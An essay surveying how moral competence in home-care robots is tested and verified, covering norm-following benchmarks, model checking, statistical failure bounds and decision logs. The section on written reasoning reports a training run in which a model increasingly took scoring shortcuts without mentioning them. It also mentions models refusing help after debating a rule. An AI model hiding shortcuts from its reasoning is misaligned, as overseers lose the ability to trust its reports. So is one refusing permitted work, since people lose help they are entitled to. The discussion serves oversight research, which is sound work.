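A model that can argue well for either side of one case may still contradict itself across several cases. Lazar describes a test for such contradictions, which he designed with Elena Ajayi and Angelica Chowdhury. They wrote 100 "ladders", each with seven versions of a statement that get steadily better or worse in one respect. A ladder about the home-care robot might run from telling one stranger about the resident's tablets to telling seven. The model chooses between each version and each of 30 unrelated statements, such as serving her lunch an hour late, and repeats each choice 20 times.

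If the model treats telling more strangers as worse, it should choose that option less often as the number rises. Suppose it chooses the late lunch over telling three strangers, but chooses telling five strangers over the late lunch. No consistent view of privacy would produce both choices, even if the model gave a good argument for each.

When asked directly, the models put the rungs in the expected order about 97% of the time. On the indirect test, where a higher score means more coherence, the best models scored between 70% and 80%. A base model, which had learned to predict text but had not yet been trained as an assistant, scored 10%. The assistant training therefore seems to improve coherence a lot, although one base model is weak evidence.

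The models were more coherent on subjects close to those covered in their safety training. Lazar suspects that this training gives a model a consistent character only on familiar subjects, and that elsewhere the model reverts to the mix of views in the text it was first trained on. His group has not yet tested the idea. If he is right, a care robot would be least predictable in unusual domestic situations that its training did not cover.

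### Norms nobody mentions

All the tests so far present the model with an explicitly moral question. People in a house mostly leave such questions unstated, as when they ask for a book and expect the robot not to walk into someone's bedroom to get it.

Zhao, Song and colleagues (2026) built *NormAct* from 550 simulated everyday scenes, each shown from the robot's point of view. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro received an ordinary goal and planned a sequence of actions. They could reach every goal by following a norm or by breaking it, for instance by using a pedestrian crossing or walking straight across the road. The instruction did not include the norm, but the picture contained the evidence for it.

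The models reached the goal in 67.4% of trials and followed the norm in 24.7%. They stayed out of private rooms in 0.7% of the relevant trials and never washed a dish they had used. When the researchers stated the rule, the models often followed norms they had previously ignored, and compliance rose to 71.3% for private rooms, 42.7% for dishes and 63.8% overall.

To find out what was missing, Zhao's team gave Gemini 3 Pro different kinds of help.

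| Help given with the picture and the goal | Reached the goal | Followed the norm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.6% | 21.6% |
| Five general norms retrieved from a database | 83.6% | 24.5% |
| A broad category, such as traffic rules | 78.9% | 43.5% |
| A written description of the relevant objects | 67.5% | 67.1% |
| The rule itself | 74.9% | 70.4% |

The description helped almost as much as the rule, even though it contained no rule or recommended action. General norms hardly helped, though nobody checked whether the five retrieved ones were relevant. Zhao and colleagues infer that Gemini already had the norms but failed to detect what in the scene called for them. This fits the NormGym results, in which models were much better at following a hidden norm than at discovering it.

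### Which mug?

Norms also help a listener work out what a speaker means. Someone serving coffee who asks for "a mug" wants a clean one, but someone washing up probably wants a dirty one. Jackson and Williams's robot used norms to rule out forbidden readings of an ambiguous command. With the mug, both readings are allowed, and the listener uses the norm to work out which one the speaker intended.

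In *Where Norms and References Collide*, Abrams, Eskandari Miandoab and colleagues (2026) varied the objects and rooms in 51 written cases of this kind to produce 9,000. They tested 12 models, all now old. GPT-4.1 did best, picking the intended object 57.0% of the time when given only a description of the scene. Adding a version of the scene in formal logic made little difference, but adding a list of the norms as well raised its score to 99.6%.

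The 57.0% score is less bad than it looks, because people chose the object that the norm pointed to, and no other, in only about half of their answers to the 51 original cases. In another third, they chose it along with other objects. Abrams and colleagues had also dropped the cases in which another object got more votes, so the remaining ones favoured the norms. The list of norms may have helped partly by showing the model which of several sensible readings the researchers counted as correct. Still, GPT-4.1 scored 99.6% with the list, so it could apply the norms almost perfectly. A robot would also have to see which mug was dirty, whereas the text given to the model stated this.

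### Five seconds of video

*NORA* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tests models on real first-person video, which is messier than simulated scenes and written descriptions. People annotated 190 of its 1,420 clips, and a language model annotated the rest. The tested model receives frames covering about five seconds and has to propose reasonable next actions, connecting each one to reasons and to facts visible in the scene.

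The score for a clip combines three marks between 0 and 1:

score = (actions × facts × support)^(1/3)

The mark for support depends on whether the model has attached the right facts and reasons to each action. Because the marks are multiplied, a plausible action can't make up for irrelevant reasons. A model with marks of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1 would score 0.4, the cube root of their product, which is well below its average mark of 0.57.

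GPT-5.2 scored highest of the 12 models, with 0.385. Most models were better at identifying facts than at working out the range of reasonable actions. In one clip, the person wearing the camera has picked up a shuttlecock and is holding it out to a nearby player. Qwen3-VL-8B, a small model, predicted a serve across the net and gave reasons about how rallies generally go. One would expect such a generic answer from a model that recognised badminton and reproduced what people usually say about it.

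A good answer can get a low score because annotators can't list every reasonable action. When two people annotated the same clips independently, their agreement was 0.82 on the facts but 0.61 on the best action.

### Whom to help first

A robot may also have to choose between people, and communities disagree about how it should. Haas and colleagues think no clever test can solve this problem, and suggest an international effort to write evaluations for particular cultures.

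*Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (Ng and Kasneci, 2026) tested four older models on nine written dilemmas in which a robot has too little time or equipment. One sets three dementia patients against one, another a child against a grandparent, and another a chief executive against a homeless patient. The models answered in English for the United States, Chinese for China, Japanese for Japan and Spanish for Mexico. With four prompt styles and 100 repetitions of each combination, they made 57,600 decisions.

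The comparison data came from the Moral Machine Experiment, in which millions of people chose whom a self-driving car should spare. People in all four countries leaned towards sparing the larger group, but this preference was much stronger among Americans than among Japanese people. The test measured whether the models' choices ranked the countries in the same order. On a scale where 1 means the same order, 0 no relation and −1 the reverse, the overall result was 0.086. Mistral Large did best, with 0.315. Describing local tendencies in the prompt improved the match most consistently, whereas telling the models to reason step by step sometimes worsened it.

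Answers matched both the order of the countries and the direction in which the local population leaned in about 31% of the English conditions and 32% of the Spanish ones, but in only 19% of the Chinese and 17% of the Japanese. This is worrying for a company that plans to sell the same robot everywhere.

It is weak evidence of moral incompetence, though. People's choices about fatal car crashes may not match their views on whom a care robot should comfort first. A model that helps three patients before one, whatever the country, might be following a defensible principle, and a robot that favoured chief executives in countries where people do would not obviously be better. Ng and Kasneci say they are describing preferences, not prescribing them.

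GPT-4o's inconsistency is more troubling. In most conditions it always treated the homeless patient before the chief executive, yet it always rebooked a celebrity's ticket before an ordinary traveller's. The two cases differ in other ways, but it is hard to think of a moral reason for fame to decide who gets a seat.

### Would people pass?

People would fail many of these tests too. The philosophers' best analyses scored little more than half marks on MoReBench, participants often disagreed about the mug, and hardly anyone's preferences would stay consistent across 100 ladders. Three people who chose one action for each of 30 video clips scored an average of 0.257 against the reference answers. The models scored between 0.281 and 0.386 when asked for one action per clip across the whole set, but the conditions differed too much for a fair comparison.

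This is a good objection to treating a low score as proof that a model can't reason morally. The absolute scores from MoReBench, the mug cases and the video clips can't prove that. NormAct's 24.7% can't either, because Zhao's team checked that a compliant plan existed for every scene, which doesn't show how often people would choose it.

The objection is weaker against comparisons of a model with itself. Gemini's compliance more than tripled when someone described the relevant objects, and that gap needs explaining regardless of how a person would have scored. People do overlook things until someone points them out, but hosts don't expect to have to remind a visitor before every closed bedroom door.

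Another answer, from Lazar, is that people's incoherence matters less because other people keep it in check. A carer who treats two residents inconsistently has colleagues who notice and a manager who can discipline her. A robot could have some of these checks too, but someone has to build them. Lazar also sees no reason to hold robots only to the human standard. An agency that puts the same model into a thousand homes has a practical reason to want a higher one.

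### From text to sight and action

Success in text does not reliably carry over to robots. The models that Lazar's group tested found the relevant features of a written case even among many distractions, while the models in NormAct mostly ignored the norms in a picture. Bhamidipaty and colleagues found a similar drop when Claude models went from written hypotheticals to controlling a simulated robot. The studies used different tasks, so the differences between their scores do not isolate the effect of vision.

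Even the comparison within NormAct leaves the cause uncertain. The written description put the picture into words, but a person also chose which objects to mention. Gemini may have failed to detect the objects in the picture, or it may have detected them but failed to treat them as relevant. A description of everything in the room, including the curtains, would help to distinguish these two explanations.

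The three models also had difficulty acting on a norm. Even when given the rule, they broke it in more than a third of trials. As the hints became more explicit, fewer failures came from overlooking the norm and more from giving up either the norm or the goal to satisfy the other. Pattison and colleagues found something comparable in text, where models often discussed whether a rule deserved to be obeyed and then refused to help anyway. None of these studies used a physical robot, which would also have to carry out the plan while people moved about and interrupted it.

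Zhao's team found a partial remedy. They trained a two-billion-parameter model to look at the picture first and write a short note about the evidence and the norm it suggested. The model identified the right norm 67.3% of the time, and its notes raised Gemini's compliance from 21.6% to 50.2%. In the resident's house, a useful note would record that her pill box is open on the table and that the visitor is about to sit down beside it.

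## What can be verified under each approach

Every test described so far samples what a machine says or does. In the paper that rejected the moral Turing test, Arnold and Scheutz proposed replacing imitation with verification, which means showing from a system's design what it will do and why. An inspector would trace how the robot gets from what it perceives, through the reasons it derives, to what it does. The inspector could also change a fact and see what the robot would do instead. For the home-care robot, the inspector would find where the design stores the resident's consent, switch it from no to yes, and check that the robot no longer refuses.

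Arnold and Scheutz admit that verifying encoded norms is difficult. An engineer can trace a handful of norms, but a household robot needs a great many, and it is unclear whether the method works for that many. Rules strict enough to check may also be too inflexible for ordinary social life.

An inspector may want to know whether the robot follows its norms, whether those norms are the right ones, or whether the reason it gives for an action determined that action. Answering one of these questions can leave the other two unanswered.

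### Checking every case

Suppose the home-care robot uses three yes-or-no facts to decide whether to name the resident's medicine: whether she has consented, whether there is an emergency, and whether the person asking is on her care team. Under its written rule, it names the medicine if at least one is true and refuses otherwise. The three facts give 2³ = 8 cases.

| The person asking has | No emergency | Emergency |
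|---|---|---|
| Neither consent nor a place on the care team | Refuse | Tell |
| Consent only | Tell | Tell |
| A place on the care team only | Tell | Tell |
| Both | Tell | Tell |

There are only eight possible cases, so an engineer who runs the program on all of them knows what it will decide from any facts it receives.

Model checking does the same job for programs too big for a table. The engineer writes the required property as a formula, often in temporal logic, and the checker explores every possible run of the system. When a run depends on outside information, the checker tries each possible value in turn, following the run to its end before going back to try the next. If any run breaks the property, the checker returns that run as a counterexample.

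*Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) distinguishes checking a model of a system from checking the program itself. A proof about a model may not hold for the robot. When researchers modelled an early ethical robot on a five-by-five grid, one version of the model gave very different probabilities from their experiments. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) recommends writing the robot's decision-maker in a language whose checker examines the code the robot will run. The checking happens beforehand, so it doesn't slow the robot down.

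### What researchers have proved

Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016), in *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, applied model checking to an agent that chooses between plans suggested by a separate planner. It is a belief-desire-intention agent, meaning that its program keeps explicit lists of its beliefs, goals and current actions. In the case study of uncrewed aircraft, each plan came labelled with any collision it would cause and any rule of the air it would break. A policy ranked these violations by their seriousness in context.

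According to *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018), the checker established that the agent chose a plan violating a principle only if every other available plan was worse. Dennis and colleagues add that the agent does so "to the best of its beliefs". If the planner failed to label a plan as causing a collision, the agent could choose that plan and the theorem would still be true.

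In *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots* (2019), Bremner, Dennis and colleagues moved from a hypothetical aircraft to physical robots. They put two Nao robots in a 3 by 2.5 metre arena. One stood in for a human and walked towards an object the researchers had designated dangerous. The other had an extra layer of software that simulated, scored and compared its options using Asimov's laws, which put human safety first, obedience second and the robot's own safety third. The team picked these laws because they are simple and well known, not because they are good ones.

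In one trial, the second robot predicted that the human stand-in was heading for danger and considered five destinations, only two of which would keep the stand-in far enough from it. The robot walked to the one less dangerous for itself, and the stand-in stopped. The paper describes a single demonstration for each set-up, so it doesn't establish how often the method works.

The proofs concern the part of the software that compares the options, and there is one property for each law. The second property, for example, is that the robot picks the option that takes it further from where it was ordered to go only if the alternative would have put the human in more danger. With two options, the checker confirmed each property in under a minute, after exploring 1,192 states, but with three options the researchers gave up after a week.

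The growth in the number of combinations is easy to reproduce. With two options, each law has three possible results (the first option is better, the second is better, or neither is), so three laws give 3³ = 27 combinations. Three options make three pairs, so each law has 3³ = 27 sets of results and the three laws together have 27³ = 19,683, before counting the extra rules that break ties.

Many of these combinations are impossible, such as A being safer than B, B safer than C, and C safer than A. When the comparisons are circular, the program selects nothing, so the property that the robot eventually selects something failed. Bremner and colleagues then added the assumption that the comparisons are never circular. This let them prove every property for three options, though each of the laws took between 64 and 77 hours and required 1.7 million states.

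The assumption is safe for distances, and Bremner and colleagues give informal proofs based on ordinary facts about space. It would be less safe for a robot that compared replies by how kind they were. Bremner and colleagues suggest monitoring such assumptions while the robot is working, so that it can react when one no longer holds. In the resident's house, a monitor might detect that her daughter has arrived as both a visitor and a carer, which violates the proof's assumption that nobody is both.

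Bremner and colleagues concede that nobody can prove a robot will always do the right thing in an unpredictable world, but they say "we can show its actions are taken for the right reasons". This is close to what moral competence requires, although "right" here only means that the reasons match the code of ethics the robot's designers gave it.

### Three thousand trials without a failure

A language model that learned discretion from examples has no table of eight cases. The agency can only ask it for the medicine many times and count the disclosures. Suppose it runs 3,000 independent trials and the robot never discloses anything improperly. If the true rate of failure is *p*, the probability of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. Setting that equal to 5% gives the highest rate that the result leaves plausible:

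(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3 ÷ 3,000 = 0.1%

The agency can then say with 95% confidence that the robot fails less than about once in a thousand requests. If the agency has 1,000 robots and each gets ten such requests a day, there could still be about ten improper disclosures every day. Ruling out a rate above one in a million would take about three million trials, and the agency would have to start over whenever someone retrains the model.

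Independence is also hard to achieve. If the tester wrote 100 requests and ran each 30 times, the 3,000 runs may provide little more information than 100 independent trials, for which the same calculation gives a bound of about 3%.

Above all, the bound covers only requests like those tested. The AI shipping clerk that Baines's group trained usually broke the charter when the charter and the cheapest option called for different crews. A tester who drew 3,000 cases in which both called for the same crew could have seen 3,000 correct choices. A visitor determined to find out what the resident takes will look for a wording that the testers didn't try.

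Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, accept that current methods may be unable to formally verify a system that learned its ethics entirely from data. They think testing such a system is still worthwhile, and better when the testers have stated what they want it to do. *Formal Raising* (2026) cites work by Priya and Rao that applied theorem proving, a formal method, to loan prediction and to COMPAS, software that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. Both tasks are much narrower than a conversational robot's.

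Learning doesn't itself prevent verification. Dennis and Fisher point out that if a system learns norms and stores them as explicit rules, existing verification techniques apply to those rules. Bremner and colleagues mention GENETH, a robot system that learned its ethical principle from ethicists' judgements and stores it in a form that allows transparent explanations. So a robot that works out a confidentiality rule by watching carers and writes it down can be as open to checking as one whose designers wrote the rule, although the checker could not show that the robot had worked out the right rule.

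### True proofs and false facts

The proof about the eight cases does not cover whether the robot reads the facts correctly. Suppose it misreads one fact in one request out of fifty. The robot refuses only when the person asking has no consent, is not on the care team and has found no emergency. If a curious neighbour fits that description and the robot misreads any one of the three facts, it will disclose the medicine while still following its verified rule.

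The robot would answer about 60 of 3,000 requests from people like him. An agency that tested the whole robot would discover this almost immediately, but an engineer who read only the proof would not.

Comparing a proof that the rules never fail with a 0.1% bound on a learned model's failures unfairly favors the proof. If the agency tested the learned model in a real room with real visitors, the 0.1% includes errors from misreading the room, which the proof leaves out. A fair comparison would add the error rate of whatever supplies the facts to the rules, which in a modern robot is usually another learned model. That rate could be well above one in fifty, since the Claude models in Bhamidipaty's simulated house often misunderstood what was around them.

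Separating the rules from the perception still has advantages. Engineers can test whether the robot recognises a paramedic more easily than whether it behaves well, and if it fails, they know what to repair. They can also see which errors would change its decision. For example, if the resident is unconscious and the person asking is on her care team, the robot would still tell that person if it misread only one of those facts. The engineers could have the robot ask for confirmation only when a single mistaken fact would change its decision.

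### Robots that contain language models

In newer designs, a language model also turns people's words into the norms or plans that the formal part checks. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) reviews several such designs. RoboGuard uses a trusted language model to turn safety rules into temporal logic, then builds a controller that reconciles the rules with a plan that may be malicious. The Safety Chip translates constraints from ordinary language and removes any proposed action that would violate them. *As You Wish* (2026) describes a system for farm robots that automatically plans a mission and formally verifies it, so that someone with no robotics training can be sure the plan satisfies the request.

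Each guarantee is relative to a formula, and somebody or something has to write the formula. Suppose the resident says, "Don't tell visitors what I take unless it's an emergency." A language model might produce either of these:

always (tell → emergency)

always (emergency → tell)

One encoded norm forbids the robot from sharing the information with visitors except in an emergency. Another requires the robot to share it in an emergency and permits sharing at any other time. Both are well formed, and a checker could prove that the robot obeys the second even if it answers every neighbour who asks. The review cites a case study in which GPT-5 usually produced formal models with correct syntax, but whether the models had the intended meaning remained unresolved.

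Another system, SELP, has the language model write several formulas and chooses one by vote. If each attempt is right 80% of the time and the errors are independent, a majority of three is right 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 ≈ 90% of the time. Voting can't help much if the model misreads "unless" the same way on every attempt.

The review reports that blocking a software agent's unsafe actions can also prevent the agent from completing its task. A check that removed every sentence about medicine would protect the resident's privacy, but it would also stop the robot from reminding her to take her tablets.

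The proofs for these robots can show that a plan satisfies a formula, given a model of the world. They don't show that the formula captures what the resident said, or that what she said covers the situation.

### The house that would not evacuate

Dennis and Fisher describe a smart home that would not evacuate its occupants from a fire. Its designers had programmed it with the principle of double effect, a doctrine from Catholic theology about actions with both good and bad consequences. On their reading, the good must outweigh the bad, and the bad must not be the means to the good.

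The fire breaks out in the dark, and the house can switch on the lights and tell everyone to leave. The designers gave the lights being on a value of −1, because they use electricity, and people being safe a value of 10. The total is 9, so the good clearly outweighs the bad. But people can't see to leave unless the lights are on, so something with a negative value is the means to their safety. The program therefore classified the evacuation as impermissible.

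The program had applied the principle correctly. Dennis and Fisher use the example to argue that a system still needs verification after the people affected have approved its values and priorities. Each line in the example looked like common sense, and they think many people would have approved it without noticing the result. They had meant the house to evacuate whenever there was a fire, at any time of day, and they recommend checking such scenarios as well as the general rule. The designers couldn't agree at first on how to repair the example. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating electricity use as a further result of the lights being on, which would remove it from the chain that leads to safety.

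The home-care robot's table has a fault of the same kind. It has the robot tell anyone on the care team, including the daughter who fills the pill box, even if her mother has asked the robot not to mention a new drug. A checker cannot detect this, because the program does what was specified and no fact in it represents the mother's request. Someone who knew the family might notice the fault by reading the table, and the designer could then add a fourth fact and check 16 cases.

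Formulas are harder to read than tables, and even experts get them wrong. Bremner and colleagues explain in words that, under their third property, if the robot picks the option that is more dangerous for itself, the alternative must have been worse for the human or for its orders. In the printed formula, the human's danger and the robot's danger are swapped. As printed, the property applies only when the robot has picked the option that is worse for the human, which the first law already rules out, so a checker would pass it however carelessly the robot treated its own safety. The mistake is probably in the write-up and not in the property they ran, but a checker would not detect this kind of mistake. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* mentions translating formulas back into ordinary language so that people without formal training can compare them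 with what they wanted.

No checker can resolve a disagreement about which norms are right. For example, the daughter may think she should know about the new drug, while her mother thinks she shouldn't.

### Can a model's written reasoning serve as the record?

A planner that compares stored norms builds its explanation from the comparison that determined its choice, so the stated reason is the actual reason by design. If a language model then rewords the explanation, an engineer can check the new wording against the stored reason.

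Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, but the same network produces both, and nothing guarantees that the reasoning mentions everything that influenced the answer. If a language model alone runs the home-care robot, the robot might write, "She has not consented, and this is not an emergency, so I should refuse." This looks like the path from facts to reasons to action that Arnold and Scheutz wanted, but it may leave out something that influenced the refusal.

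Training can make a model's written reasoning a less accurate record of what it does. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyses a small training run, not used for any product, that put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Words associated with shortcuts (ways of getting a high score without properly doing the task) became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

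If those signs track the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were about 126 at the end, and the number that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11 to 46. The number it did mention fell from 89 to about 80, so an inspector who relied on the reasoning would have concluded that the problem was shrinking. In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the pressure caused the omissions.

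A care agency could easily produce the same effect. If it finds "the neighbour seems nice, so I'll tell him" in the robot's reasoning and trains the robot not to write such things, the robot may stop writing them but still tell neighbours who seem nice.

Google's result comes from one small run on text tasks, and the model's shortcuts were not breaches of confidence. At the start of the run, the model mentioned nearly nine in ten of its shortcuts, and a monitor that catches most problems is still valuable. But the result shows that the record's reliability depends on how the model was trained, which the family can't see. Cheng also reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, and that nobody knew this when Google released the model because the test for it did not exist yet. A model with that ability could leave out a reason if its training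 rewarded the omission.

Testers can check a stated reason by changing the facts. If the robot says it refused because the resident had not consented, they can add her consent and run the conversation again. If it still refuses, something other than the missing consent was enough to produce the first refusal. Testers can also change a detail that the reasoning never mentions, such as the visitor's accent. If the answer changes, the reasoning left out something that mattered. Haas's team proposed the same one-detail changes for testing competence, but here the tester compares the result with the robot's own explanation. These tests still only sample the robot's behavior, so 3,000 consistent explanations would again support a bound of 0.1% on the rate of inconsistent ones, and only for similar conversations.

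Interpretability research studies the activity inside the network instead of relying on the written reasoning. Researchers look for a pattern that corresponds to some concept, alter it and see how the output changes. If suppressing the pattern for "she has not consented" turned a refusal into a disclosure, that would be better evidence of why the robot refused than anything it wrote. But a pattern that tracks consent in one conversation may do something else in another, and researchers can't yet read a large model's whole decision procedure from its internal numbers, so interpretability doesn't yet provide an equivalent of the eight-case table.

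### Keeping a log

After something goes wrong, an investigator needs to know what happened in that specific case, and a general proof is of limited help. Bremner's robot carried an "ethical black box", an idea that Winfield and Jirotka took from aircraft flight recorders. It stored time-stamped entries of the robots' positions, the options and their scores, the facts the program accepted, the rule it applied and the option it chose. The researchers used this log to reconstruct each decision in their experiments.

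Suppose the home-care robot tells a visitor about the tablets and the resident complains. The log might contain the entry "consent: yes; source: visitor's statement". The family can see that the rule worked as written and that the mistake was accepting the visitor's word. The engineers know what to change, and the agency can't claim that the resident gave permission.

A log can record everything a language model received and wrote, along with the model's version. To investigate why the model gave a particular reply, engineers can rerun the conversation with one fact changed, though they may need many runs because the replies vary. The log doesn't contain a rule behind the reply unless the designer added a separate component that applies one.

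Written norms are useful for verification even if the robot learned by imitation. In the framework by Tomic and colleagues, a trajectory gives the state of the world at each moment, and researchers can use formal methods to verify it against norms. An agency could turn its robot's log into such a trajectory and search a year of visits for every disclosure made without consent. If the log is accurate, this would show whether the robot had followed the norm so far, but not whether it would follow it in the future.

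Someone also has to decide who may read the log. Bremner and colleagues complain that makers of partly automated vehicles have let only their own experts see the recorded data, and they want outsiders to have access despite companies' fears of liability. The reason for restricting access is stronger in a home, because the log lists the resident's medicines and everything she has said about them. If the agency answered the neighbour's complaint about a rude robot by sending him the full record of his visit, he would learn what the robot had refused to tell him.
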